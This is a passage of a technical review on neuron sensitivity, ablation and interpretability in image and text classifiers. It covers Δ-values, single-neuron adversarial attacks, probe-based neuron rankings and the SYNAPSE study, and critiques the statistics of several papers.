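Δ-values have the same scale problem as activation sensitivity, because rescaling a neuron changes its Δ-value but no prediction. Before ranking neurons, Suri's code therefore subtracts each neuron's average activation from its Δ-value and divides by the standard deviation of its activation. The division removes the effect of scale. The subtraction is harder to justify, because a Δ-value is already a change in activation. Subtracting the average also moves neurons with high average activations up the ranking.

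### Why earlier layers have no such formula

The formula works because nothing nonlinear lies between the last hidden layer and the logits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) can give an exact formula for the smallest change to the final layer's weights that flips a label for the same reason. But a change to an earlier neuron passes through further layers, where ReLUs switch on and off as the change grows.

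For example, suppose an earlier neuron affects the prediction only through one later neuron, which stays silent until the earlier one has risen by 3. The margin of the predicted class is then

2 − 0.8 · ReLU(δ − 3).

The true Δ-value is 5.5, since the first 3 units have no effect and the next 2.5 close the gap. But the slope at δ = 0 is zero, so anyone who extrapolated from the clean image would conclude that no change to this neuron could alter the prediction.

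Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use this kind of extrapolation for whole layers. They divide the score gap by the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients. For a single neuron, this becomes

δ ≈ (z_y − z_c) / (∂z_c/∂hᵢ − ∂z_y/∂hᵢ).

The estimate is exact in the last hidden layer because the derivatives there are the weights. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and Mouton (2024) notes in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that it can be a poor one. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) calls the exact distance from a layer's activations to the decision boundary intractable.

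That applies to moving all of a layer's neurons at once. For a neuron that outputs a single number, one can try different values of δ. Engineers who study hardware faults do this because a flipped bit in a chip's memory can corrupt one neuron without affecting the others in its layer. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest rise and the smallest fall in each neuron's output that change the prediction. In its small worked example, the prediction changes once the neuron's output falls by more than 5.39. On six image classifiers, the resulting ranges were 99.9% to 100% accurate in predicting which random bit flips would change the classification, including on test images not used in the search.

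The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) say that searching every neuron over such a wide range of values doesn't scale to large networks, so they replace the full search with a sample. They also reject gradients as a shortcut, because gradients describe small changes and a fault can cause a large one. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) instead gives a bound on how much errors in earlier neurons can change the output. The bound depends exponentially on the number of layers the errors pass through, and the output reaches it only in extreme cases.

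A channel in a convolutional layer outputs a whole grid, so "the smallest change to the neuron" also depends on which positions may change and how one measures the total change. Suri and Evans avoid these difficulties by computing Δ-values only for the last hidden layer.

### Attacks that aim at one neuron

A Δ-value describes a change inside the network, but an attacker can change only the image. Suri and Evans therefore tested whether an attacker could use Δ-values to find adversarial examples. Their attack picks a neuron i with a low Δ-value, adds the Δ-value to that neuron's clean activation, and keeps the rest of the last hidden vector as it was. This gives a target vector t. The attack then searches within the budget for an image x′ whose hidden vector is close to t. In Suri's code, the attack minimises

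‖h(x′) − t‖₂ / ‖t‖₂ + 10 · |hᵢ(x′) − tᵢ| / |tᵢ|.

The first term penalizes differences between the whole vector and the target, in which the other neurons keep their original values. The second term puts extra weight on the chosen neuron.

The table gives the share of images on which the attacks succeeded under an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks are VGG-19s, with 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. To test several neurons, Suri and Evans attacked each one separately and counted the image as a success if any of the attacks worked.

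| Network | Full PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarially trained | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, L∞ adversarially trained | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 48.6% |

On the standard ImageNet network, attacking a single sensitive neuron finds adversarial examples for 98.1% of images, which fits the claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks work "nearly as effectively" as attacks on the full model. The claim doesn't hold for the standard CIFAR-10 network, where attacking one neuron succeeds about a third as often as PGD, or for either adversarially trained network.

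Trying 16 neurons matches PGD on the standard CIFAR-10 network, but an image counts as a success if any of the 16 attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 34.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.659¹⁶ = 99.9% of images, which is the figure in the table. The comparison with PGD is still reasonable because PGD also had many attempts, with 20 random restarts.

The same calculation for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network predicts 93.5%, far above the actual 47.9%. Here the attempts tend to fail on the same images, presumably because neither method can find an adversarial example within the budget for many of them. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, 16 neurons still fall 14 points short of PGD.

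### What a single-neuron target shows

The attack behind the 98.1% figure may change every pixel, and each pixel feeds into many neurons, so the rest of the hidden vector moves along with the targeted neuron, even though the loss discourages it. The figure therefore doesn't show that changing one neuron alone is enough to make an ImageNet classifier fail.

The attack can also succeed without the chosen neuron reaching its target, because Suri's code counts a success whenever the attacked image gets a different label from the clean one. For example, if the score gap is 2 and the weight difference is 0.8, the neuron would have to rise by 2.5 to change the prediction on its own. If it rises by only 0.5, it closes 0.4 of the gap, and the attack still succeeds if other neurons close the remaining 1.6. By default, the code also uses the whole model's loss, not the target neuron's progress, to choose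 among the images the attack produces. The code has an option to record how often the neuron reaches its target, but Suri and Evans don't report those rates.

Their own results suggest that an attack often doesn't need to reach its target to change the prediction. They ordered the 512 neurons by Δ-value for each image and attacked them one at a time. Up to about the 400th neuron, the success rate in the adversarially trained networks fell as the Δ-value rose, so Δ-values help predict which neurons make good targets. Past that point the pattern disappeared. The remaining neurons have almost the same activation on every image, so hardly any input could move them by their Δ-values, but attacks that aimed for those values still produced adversarial examples.

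An attack can therefore usefully target a single neuron even if that neuron does not cause the error. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) provide further evidence. They trained generator networks to alter images so as to change one channel in a middle layer of VGG-16 as much as possible, then tested the altered images on other classifiers. The best generator changed an average of 84.0% of predictions across 16 convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier method, which attacked the whole layer. Across seven transformers, it changed 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method.

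Those other classifiers don't contain the VGG-16 neuron, so their errors must come from the pattern that the attack put into the image. Nakka and Alahi attribute the transfer to similar neurons in different networks. They also found that the earlier whole-layer attack left about 424 of the 512 neurons largely unaffected and mostly disturbed a few that respond to circular textures. Aiming at different neurons produced more varied patterns. They chose their targets by trial rather than by Δ-value: they briefly trained a generator for each of the 512 neurons, tested the generators on another classifier, and fully trained the best 40. The 84.0% therefore comes from a carefully selected neuron, not a typical one.

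### Similar Δ-values in fragile and robust networks

Suri and Evans found that adversarial training didn't raise the Δ-values of VGG-19. The standard and adversarially trained networks had similar distributions, with many low values in both, although PGD fooled the standard network on 99.9% of images and the adversarially trained one on 50.7%. This suggests that low Δ-values aren't what makes a classifier vulnerable, because if they were, adversarial training should have raised them.

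A likely explanation is that a Δ-value measures how far a neuron has to move to change the prediction, but not how far an attacker can move it within the budget. Suppose a neuron has a Δ-value of 2.5 in both networks. If an attack can raise it by 3 in the standard network but by only 0.5 in the adversarially trained one, the neuron alone can change the prediction only in the standard network. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that activations change less under attack after adversarial training.

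Δ-values are also limited because each one measures a change to a single neuron, whereas an attack can change all the neurons together. If the score gap is 2 and each of 512 neurons has a weight difference of 0.1, every neuron has a Δ-value of 20, which looks safe. But if all 512 rise together, each needs to rise by only 2/(512 × 0.1), or about 0.04. So a network can still be easy to fool even if no single neuron has much influence.

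Suri and Evans originally hoped to make classifiers more robust by removing sensitive neurons. But removing the most sensitive 20%, those with the lowest average Δ-values, lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. These figures probably describe an adversarially trained network, because the standard network's robustness was only about 2% under the L2 attack and 0.1% under the L∞ attack. Suri and Evans report the same trend for both kinds of network. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to accuracy or robustness.

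The formula suggests why. A neuron has a low Δ-value when its weights for two classes are very different, which also makes it good at telling those classes apart on ordinary images. Removing it takes away useful information along with the supposed weakness. At the other end of the ranking, roughly the last fifth of the neurons hardly vary from image to image, so they carry little information and removing them should do little harm.

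The paper gives no result for removing 20% of the neurons at random, so it isn't clear how much of the 9-point loss is due to the sensitivity of the neurons it removed. The released pruning script has an option for random removal, but a faulty check stops the script with an error whichever option the user picks.

### "Fragile neurons" in the first layer

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) looks for weak neurons in the first convolutional layer of a ResNet. It removes the layer's channels one at a time and measures the classifier's accuracy after each removal. A channel is "fragile" if accuracy without it is below the average across all removals, and "null" if accuracy is above that average.

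Under this definition, almost every network will have fragile neurons, since some removals will be worse than average even if none does much damage. The definition also does not involve attacks. Fragile neurons, like those with low Δ-values, are ones the classifier relies on for ordinary images.

A separate test, which uses only FGSM, connects the fragile channels with attacks. For each image, the paper compares the average change in output over the fragile channels with the average over the null channels. Fragile channels made up 37% of the layer but had the larger average change on about 89% of the images. The results section gives these figures for a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but the conclusion gives them for one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs.

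The contrast between 37% and 89% is less striking than it looks. The test compares averages, so the share of channels in each group isn't the right baseline. The size of the weights could also produce the result. A convolution is linear, so if K is a channel's filter and δ the change to the image, the channel's output before any later processing changes by exactly

K∗(x + δ) − K∗x = K∗δ

where ∗ stands for sliding the filter over the image. Doubling the filter's weights doubles the change. If the fragile channels had slightly larger weights on average, they could come out ahead on most images without the attack favouring them in any meaningful way. The paper doesn't divide by the size of the weights or compare FGSM with random noise.

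FGSM is also a weak basis for claims about attacks in general. With ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.5/255, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.87% to 58.88%. On MNIST, lowering accuracy from 99.42% to 79.4% took ε = 0.34, a third of the brightness range. Suri and Evans's PGD attack changed 99.9% of a standard CIFAR-10 network's predictions. It allowed perturbations about three times as large as FGSM's on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is loose, but FGSM very likely failed on many images where an iterative attack would have succeeded. The two attacks may also disturb different channels. The results therefore support only the narrow claim that one FGSM step tends to change the more important first-layer channels more than the others, and don't show that adversarial attacks target fragile neurons.

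*Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, by Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), extended the approach to every convolutional and fully connected layer of four kinds of network, again using only FGSM. They removed weights instead of whole channels and compared the remaining accuracy with a baseline that falls in proportion to the share of weights removed. The first convolutional layer and the final linear layer were fragile in every network and on every dataset tested.

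They also noticed that some networks still classified fairly well after losing all the weights in a middle layer. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which follows each convolution. It uses the average and standard deviation of each channel's activations recorded during training. It subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If the average was −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25, a channel whose output has become zero has the value (0 + 0.5)/0.25 = 2 at every position after the division. The later layers therefore still receive a constant, nonzero signal from the "removed" channel.

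A constant carries no information about whether an image shows a cat or a truck, though. In the ResNet-18 that Pravin and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, the information that survives must travel through the shortcut connections, which carry activations around groups of layers, or through the layers that remain beside a damaged shortcut. The constant also matters for the earlier paper, because ResNets normalise the output of the first layer too. Some of the accuracy lost when a "fragile" channel is dropped may come from the unusual constant that replaces it, rather than from losing what the channel detected.

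## Switching neurons off to see what a classifier depends on

Ablation sets chosen neurons to zero, or shrinks them, to see what the classifier loses. Zhang and colleagues' shrinking test and Suri and Evans's pruning were both ablations. A complete ablation experiment has four steps:

- rank the neurons by some measure of importance;
- set the top k to zero while the classifier processes test inputs;
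- measure how much accuracy falls;
- do the same with k neurons chosen at random.

Suppose zeroing the 500 top-ranked neurons lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60%. If zeroing 500 random neurons lowers it to 62%, losing almost any 500 neurons does similar damage, and the top-ranked ones are barely more important than the rest. If accuracy stays at 89% with the random neurons zeroed, the top-ranked neurons matter much more than most. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), zeroing 26 neurons associated with classical music and jazz changed a music classifier's predictions, while zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect.

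### Fair comparisons

A single random set of neurons is not enough for a reliable comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons associated with each of 16 concepts in a language model with random sets of the same size. A few random sets happened to include neurons the model relied on heavily, so the spread of results across random sets kept growing as more sets were drawn.

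The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the ranked set does more damage than all N random sets, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), the chance that it would do the most damage if it were just another random set. With 20 random sets the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough for one test but not for 16 at once. With 320 it is 1/321, and multiplying by 16 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05. By this standard, the ranked neurons mattered for 2 of the 16 concepts early in training and for 8 at the end.

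The random neurons should also resemble the ranked ones in other respects, such as layer and weight size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) zeroed 2,672 neurons in a small language model and compared them with equally many random neurons from the same layers, redrawn five times. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also controlled for weight size. Removing the neurons with the largest weights made Llama-3.1-8B worse, but did not cause the complete collapse caused by removing the paper's "keystone" neurons.

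Zeroing a neuron can also affect the next layer even when the neuron carries no information about the input. For example, if a neuron outputs 5 on every text, zeroing it shifts the next layer's input every time, whereas replacing each activation with the neuron's average changes nothing. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, probably because zero is a common output after a ReLU, while a channel hardly ever outputs its average activation map.

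### Image networks and single classes

Morcos and colleagues studied how networks that generalise to new images differ from those that only memorise their training images. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. When they zeroed a growing share of the neurons in random order, the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels with varied settings, resistance to this ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

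Resistance to ablation can also come from the training method. Dropout zeroes a random share of neurons at each training step. Networks that memorised their training data while using dropout withstood ablation up to about that share, then deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network copies its information into just enough neurons to withstand the dropout used in training.

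They also tested whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. Their measure of class selectivity is

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. Averages of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from removing a neuron: the rank correlation was 0.095 in a small MNIST network and −0.428 in a CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

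Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show what such neurons do. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall fall is small because it is averaged over all the classes. An average fall of 0.2 points across 365 classes is a net total of 73 points, and these two classes account for about half of it.

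Removing a more selective neuron tended to reduce overall accuracy less but accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Almost any removal will look somewhat harmful on the worst of 365 classes, but chance can't explain the 23-point drop for hostel, which is 46 of that class's 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten channels this way lowered that accuracy by more than 40 points, while removing random channels made a negligible difference.

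Later work supports both sides. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing the most class-selective channels of a fully trained ResNet-50 reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that the effect of removing one neuron is hard to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information. It adds that ablating a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn.

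One way to test for redundancy is to let the rest of the network adapt. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) zeroes one group of units, retrains the network with that group held at zero, and records the accuracy r_i that the network recovers. It does this for n groups and calculates each group's "irreplaceability":

R_i = (r_max + ε − r_i) / (n(r_max + ε) − Σ r_j)

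where r_max is the best recovered accuracy and ε is a small constant. The units here are individual weights, although the paper calls them neurons. With three groups, recovered accuracies of 90%, 88% and 80%, and a negligible ε, the scores are 0, 1/6 and 5/6. Accuracies of 90.0%, 89.8% and 89.0% give exactly the same scores, so a high R_i can belong to a group that the network barely misses.

### Ranking text neurons with a linear probe

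In text studies, researchers often rank neurons with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on a network's activations. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed the method on translation networks and language models. They record a network's activations for each word, then train a probe to predict a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. The probe's weights θ minimise

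−Σ log P(label | activations) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ².

The λ₁ term pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and the λ₂ term spreads weight across neurons that carry similar information. For each label, the method sorts the neurons from largest to smallest absolute weight and selects the top neurons that together make up a small share of the total. It then raises that share step by step, ranking neurons higher the earlier they are selected.

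The table shows how well a probe identified English parts of speech from a translation network's activations. For the middle column, Dalvi and colleagues kept some neurons and zeroed the rest in the input to the trained probe. For the last column, they trained a new probe on only the neurons they had kept.

| Neurons kept | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
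| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The ranking clearly affects the original probe's accuracy, but even the lowest-ranked tenth of the neurons contains enough information for a new probe to be right four times in five. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag is already 91.6% accurate, so a probe could score well by recognising words even if the network did not represent grammar at all. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) checks for this with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels for words. A probe that does well on these tasks is probably memorising.

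Dalvi and colleagues then zeroed neurons in the translation network itself. Instead of using the probe, they ranked neurons by how closely their activations matched those of some neuron in a separately trained network. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this cross-network ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. The top neurons in the probe rankings mattered less to translation than the top neurons in the cross-network ranking. *NeuroX* (2018) presents a toolkit that includes both methods.

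A probe can rank a neuron highly even if the network never uses it. Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every text, but the later layers use only one of them. If the probe needs a total weight of w, the penalty Σθ² is w² when all the weight is on one neuron and w²/2 when the two share it equally. The equal split has the smaller penalty, so the probe gives both neurons the same weight and rank, although zeroing the unused one doesn't change the network's output. Scale also affects the ranking, since a neuron with activations half as large needs twice the weight to make the same contribution.

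Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, zeroed neurons in a multilingual version of BERT that various methods had ranked as important for properties such as tense and gender. In most settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing how often the model predicted the wrong word. In some settings, zeroing from the bottom of the ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. Some probes were also more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than other probes were with their own best ranking, so a probe's accuracy is not a reliable test of the ranking it produces.

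Redundancy is the other reason zeroing highly ranked neurons may have no effect. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, grouped BERT's neurons by how correlated their activations were and kept one random neuron from each group. New classifiers trained on the remaining 15% of neurons were as accurate on average as classifiers trained on all the neurons. The grouping allowed average correlations as low as 0.3, so the discarded neurons were not necessarily copies of the ones kept. The result also doesn't show that BERT itself would keep working without 85% of its neurons, because the classifiers were new.

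### SYNAPSE

Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, use probe rankings to test how robust text classifiers are. They study BERT and three related models: DistilBERT, which has 6 layers instead of 12, and BigBird and Longformer, which accept longer inputs. The main task is to recognise malware from its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The classifier reads a sequence of these calls as if it were a text and chooses among five labels, "normal" and four kinds of malware. The procedure, which adapts NeuroX, has six steps:

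- run each sequence through the classifier and record the CLS vector after every layer;
- train a linear probe on these vectors to predict the label, leaving the classifier unchanged;
- score each neuron for each class by the absolute value of its probe weight, and add up the scores over all classes to get a global ranking;
- select the top k = ⌊p · H · L⌋ neurons, where p is the chosen share, H the number of neurons per layer and L the number of layers;
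- run the test inputs while "hooks", small functions attached to the layers, set the selected neurons to zero;
- remove the hooks and check that the original score returns.

Silencing 30% of BERT's 9,216 neurons means setting 2,764 of them to zero. The table reports weighted F1 for the global ranking. A class's F1 combines precision (the share of items given the label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of items in the class that are given the label). Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size, and a perfect score is 1.

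| Model | None silenced | 20% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.575 | 0.482 | 0.147 |
| BigBird | 0.785 | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.581 | 0.246 | 0.079 |
| DistilBERT | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Longformer | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.768 | 0.535 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

BERT's score doesn't fall until more than 30% of the neurons are silenced, and BigBird's score rises when 20% are silenced. When Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues silenced the neurons ranked highest for a single class, the F1 of some classes fell to 0. In BigBird, the F1 for TheTick, a malware type, fell to 0 after they silenced 40% of the neurons, and they report little harm to the other classes at that point.

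They also tested a BERT model that recognises six emotions in texts from Google's GoEmotions dataset. Silencing 60% of the neurons lowered its score from 0.860 to 0.300. They conclude that the information each task needs is spread over broad, overlapping sets of neurons, and that this redundancy makes the classifiers stable.

### What the SYNAPSE data can support

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons, so the main result has two possible explanations. BERT may keep its score with 30% of its neurons zeroed because other neurons carry the same information, or because the probe picked neurons that BERT doesn't use. The second explanation would be more likely if zeroing a random 30% lowered the score more. The fall to 0.300 on GoEmotions may not depend on which neurons were chosen, since zeroing a random 60% might lower the score as much.

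The test sets also seem to be very small. In the GoEmotions results, 8 changed predictions make up 16% of the total and 29 make up 58%, which implies 50 items. In the malware experiments that alter the final layer, every accuracy and every share of predictions is a multiple of 2%, as one would expect with 50 items. At an accuracy of 0.76, the 95% interval for 50 items is

±1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ ±0.12.

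BigBird's rise from 0.785 to 0.832 would then amount to two or three items. Even if three predictions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.25. Elsewhere the paper gives BigBird's unsilenced score as 0.831, which would make the rise only 0.001. On GoEmotions, silencing one class's neurons raised the score from 0.860 to 0.882, but that is a difference of about one item in the best of several runs.

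The lowest scores can be explained by a classifier giving every input the same label. If that label is correct for a share s of the inputs, the weighted F1 is 2s²/(1 + s). For 11 items out of 50, this is 0.079, exactly the score of BigBird and Longformer at 95%. For 7 out of 50 it is 0.034, which is BigBird's overall score at the end of the tests that silenced the neurons for TheTick and for another malware type, Bashlite. Both types had an F1 of 0 by then, but a classifier that always gives the same label has an F1 of 0 for every other class. DistilBERT's results are better evidence of damage to one class, because its F1 for "normal" fell to 0 while its overall score was still 0.481.

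DistilBERT's resistance to global silencing is doubtful for another reason. According to a note to one of the later tables, the probe gave all of DistilBERT's neurons zero importance. If the global ranking came from the same probe, the "top" 50% was an arbitrary half. Layer position may also matter. If the hooks zero only the CLS vector, later layers can refill it from the other tokens, so a classifier could still work after losing many early neurons, even with no redundancy within the CLS vector.

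The paper's comparisons with attacks contain errors too. According to the text, adding random noise to the input embeddings cuts BigBird's performance by more than half at high noise levels, but BigBird's score in the table is 0.8306 at every level, and the text then describes it as almost unaffected. The same table's BERT row repeats DistilBERT's scores to four decimal places.

The FGSM results are also unreliable, because the stated drops don't match the scores. Under the strongest version of the attack, BERT falls from its baseline of 0.683 to 0.3015, a drop of 56%, but the table gives 23.1%. Longformer falls from 0.852 to 0.541, a drop of 37%, but the table gives 11.0%. Neither table is therefore a sound basis for ranking the four models by robustness.

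### Surviving ablation and surviving an attack

Even a well-controlled ablation would not measure resistance to attacks. Zeroing a neuron removes its information, whereas an attack can make that information misleading. Suppose 100 neurons each have an activation of 1 and add 0.02 to the correct class's margin, which is therefore 2. Zeroing 60 of them lowers the margin to 0.8, so the classifier is still right, and zeroing all 100 would only lower it to 0. If an attack instead changes the same 60 activations from 1 to −1, those neurons contribute −1.2 and the margin becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the classifier is wrong.

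Antverg and Belinkov's experiments show how large the difference can be. Instead of zeroing neurons, they shifted each one towards its average value for a different label:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵢ (average of hᵢ for the new label − average of hᵢ for the old label)

Here αᵢ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 to change the grammatical gender of Spanish words made the model's prediction wrong 49% of the time, compared with 1% when the same neurons were zeroed. In 37% of cases the shifted model predicted the right word in the wrong form, so the shift often changed the intended property and little else. But αᵢ went up to 8, which moves the top neurons far beyond the usual difference between the labels. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the direction of the shift.

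*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids such extreme values. It replaced neurons' activations in Qwen2.5-32B, a large language model, with zeros, averages, or the same neurons' activations on another input that called for a different answer. Activations from the other input lowered accuracy most, even though they are values the neurons really take.

Corrupting weights can also do far more harm than silencing neurons. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) flipped the signs of selected weights in BERT and two related classifiers, and reports average relative falls in accuracy of 70% to 83%. These figures are hard to take literally because all three tasks have only two labels. On one task, BERT's reported relative fall of 76% from 87.75% would leave an accuracy of about 21%. Either the damaged classifier is wrong far more often than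 random guessing would be, or the measure corrects for guessing.

Like Δ-values, all these experiments change activity inside the network directly, and an attacker may be unable to produce such changes within the budget. Finding out which neurons matter in an attack would require ablating them while the classifier processes attacked inputs.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) switches off attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in BERT-type classifiers that detect toxic comments. Its attack uses gradients to guide word replacements that BERT proposes, so it produces actual text. Removing certain heads lowered the loss on attacked comments, and the paper had already identified these heads as bottlenecks. This doesn't prove that the classifier would be safer without them, because the attack is tuned to the intact network and almost any change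 to the network might spoil it. A stronger test would remove the heads, attack the altered classifier afresh, and compare the result with that of removing random heads.

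## What individual neurons respond to, and whether the description survives an attack

Ablation can show that a classifier depends on a neuron, but not what the neuron responds to. Researchers usually describe what it responds to in a few words, such as "bird head" or "striped texture", after studying its activations on ordinary images. An attack is a hard test of such a description, because it can change the neuron's activation a lot while the image looks almost the same to a person.

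### Three ways to describe a neuron

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the few that activate it most. But things tend to appear together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

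Feature visualisation avoids this problem by synthesising an image for the neuron. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation a(x):

x ← x + α · ∇ₓa(x)

where α is the step size. This is close to a PGD attack, with the activation in place of the loss and no perturbation budget. In an ordinary network it therefore tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but look like nothing in particular. To suppress these patterns, researchers shift and rotate the image slightly as they go. They also synthesise several images at once and reward variety among them, so that a neuron with several unrelated triggers shows more than one.

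Bau and Zhou's group took a third approach, which compares neurons with concepts that people have already marked in images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, their program

- finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset exceed;
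- enlarges the channel's grid to the size of each image and keeps the pixels above that value, which form the neuron's mask M;
- compares the mask with the region L that a concept occupies.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where |·| counts pixels and the sums run over the images. Take two images of 100 pixels each. In one, the mask covers 20 pixels, a dog covers 40, and they share 15, so the union is 45. The other has no dog, but the mask covers 5 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 5. The IoU for "dog" is (15 + 0)/(45 + 5) = 0.3. Each neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

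That cut-off is low. A mask and a concept of equal area pass if they share only about 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for not justifying the cut-off. It may be low partly because the mask is so small. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many neurons get labels but not how the networks rank. The method is therefore better at comparing networks than at establishing what one neuron detects.

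People also checked the automatic labels in AlexNet, for neurons where raters had agreed with an earlier description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

Another of their experiments bears on whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those channels, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network could classify exactly as before, but the number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. The original neurons therefore match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

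Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, works with unlabelled images and any list of words. It uses CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, to score how well each word fits each image. It then chooses the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations on the same images. Suppose a neuron's activations on four images are 9, 7, 0 and 1. If "dog" fits the first two images well and "grass" fits the first and third, the neuron gets the label "dog". But if every dog in the image set stands on grass, the two words will have similar scores and the label could be either. CLIP's mistakes also carry over into the labels.

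### Class selectivity and two kinds of robustness

Class selectivity, the measure Morcos and colleagues used in their ablations, can be computed without concept labels. It ranges from 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one, such as dogs. Highly selective neurons are the easiest to name after a class, so one might hope that networks made of them would be easier to understand and more robust.

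Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested the robustness half of this by controlling selectivity during training. They minimised

cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity)

where a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the final layer, which has to be selective. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 5 to 20 copies of each network at each setting.

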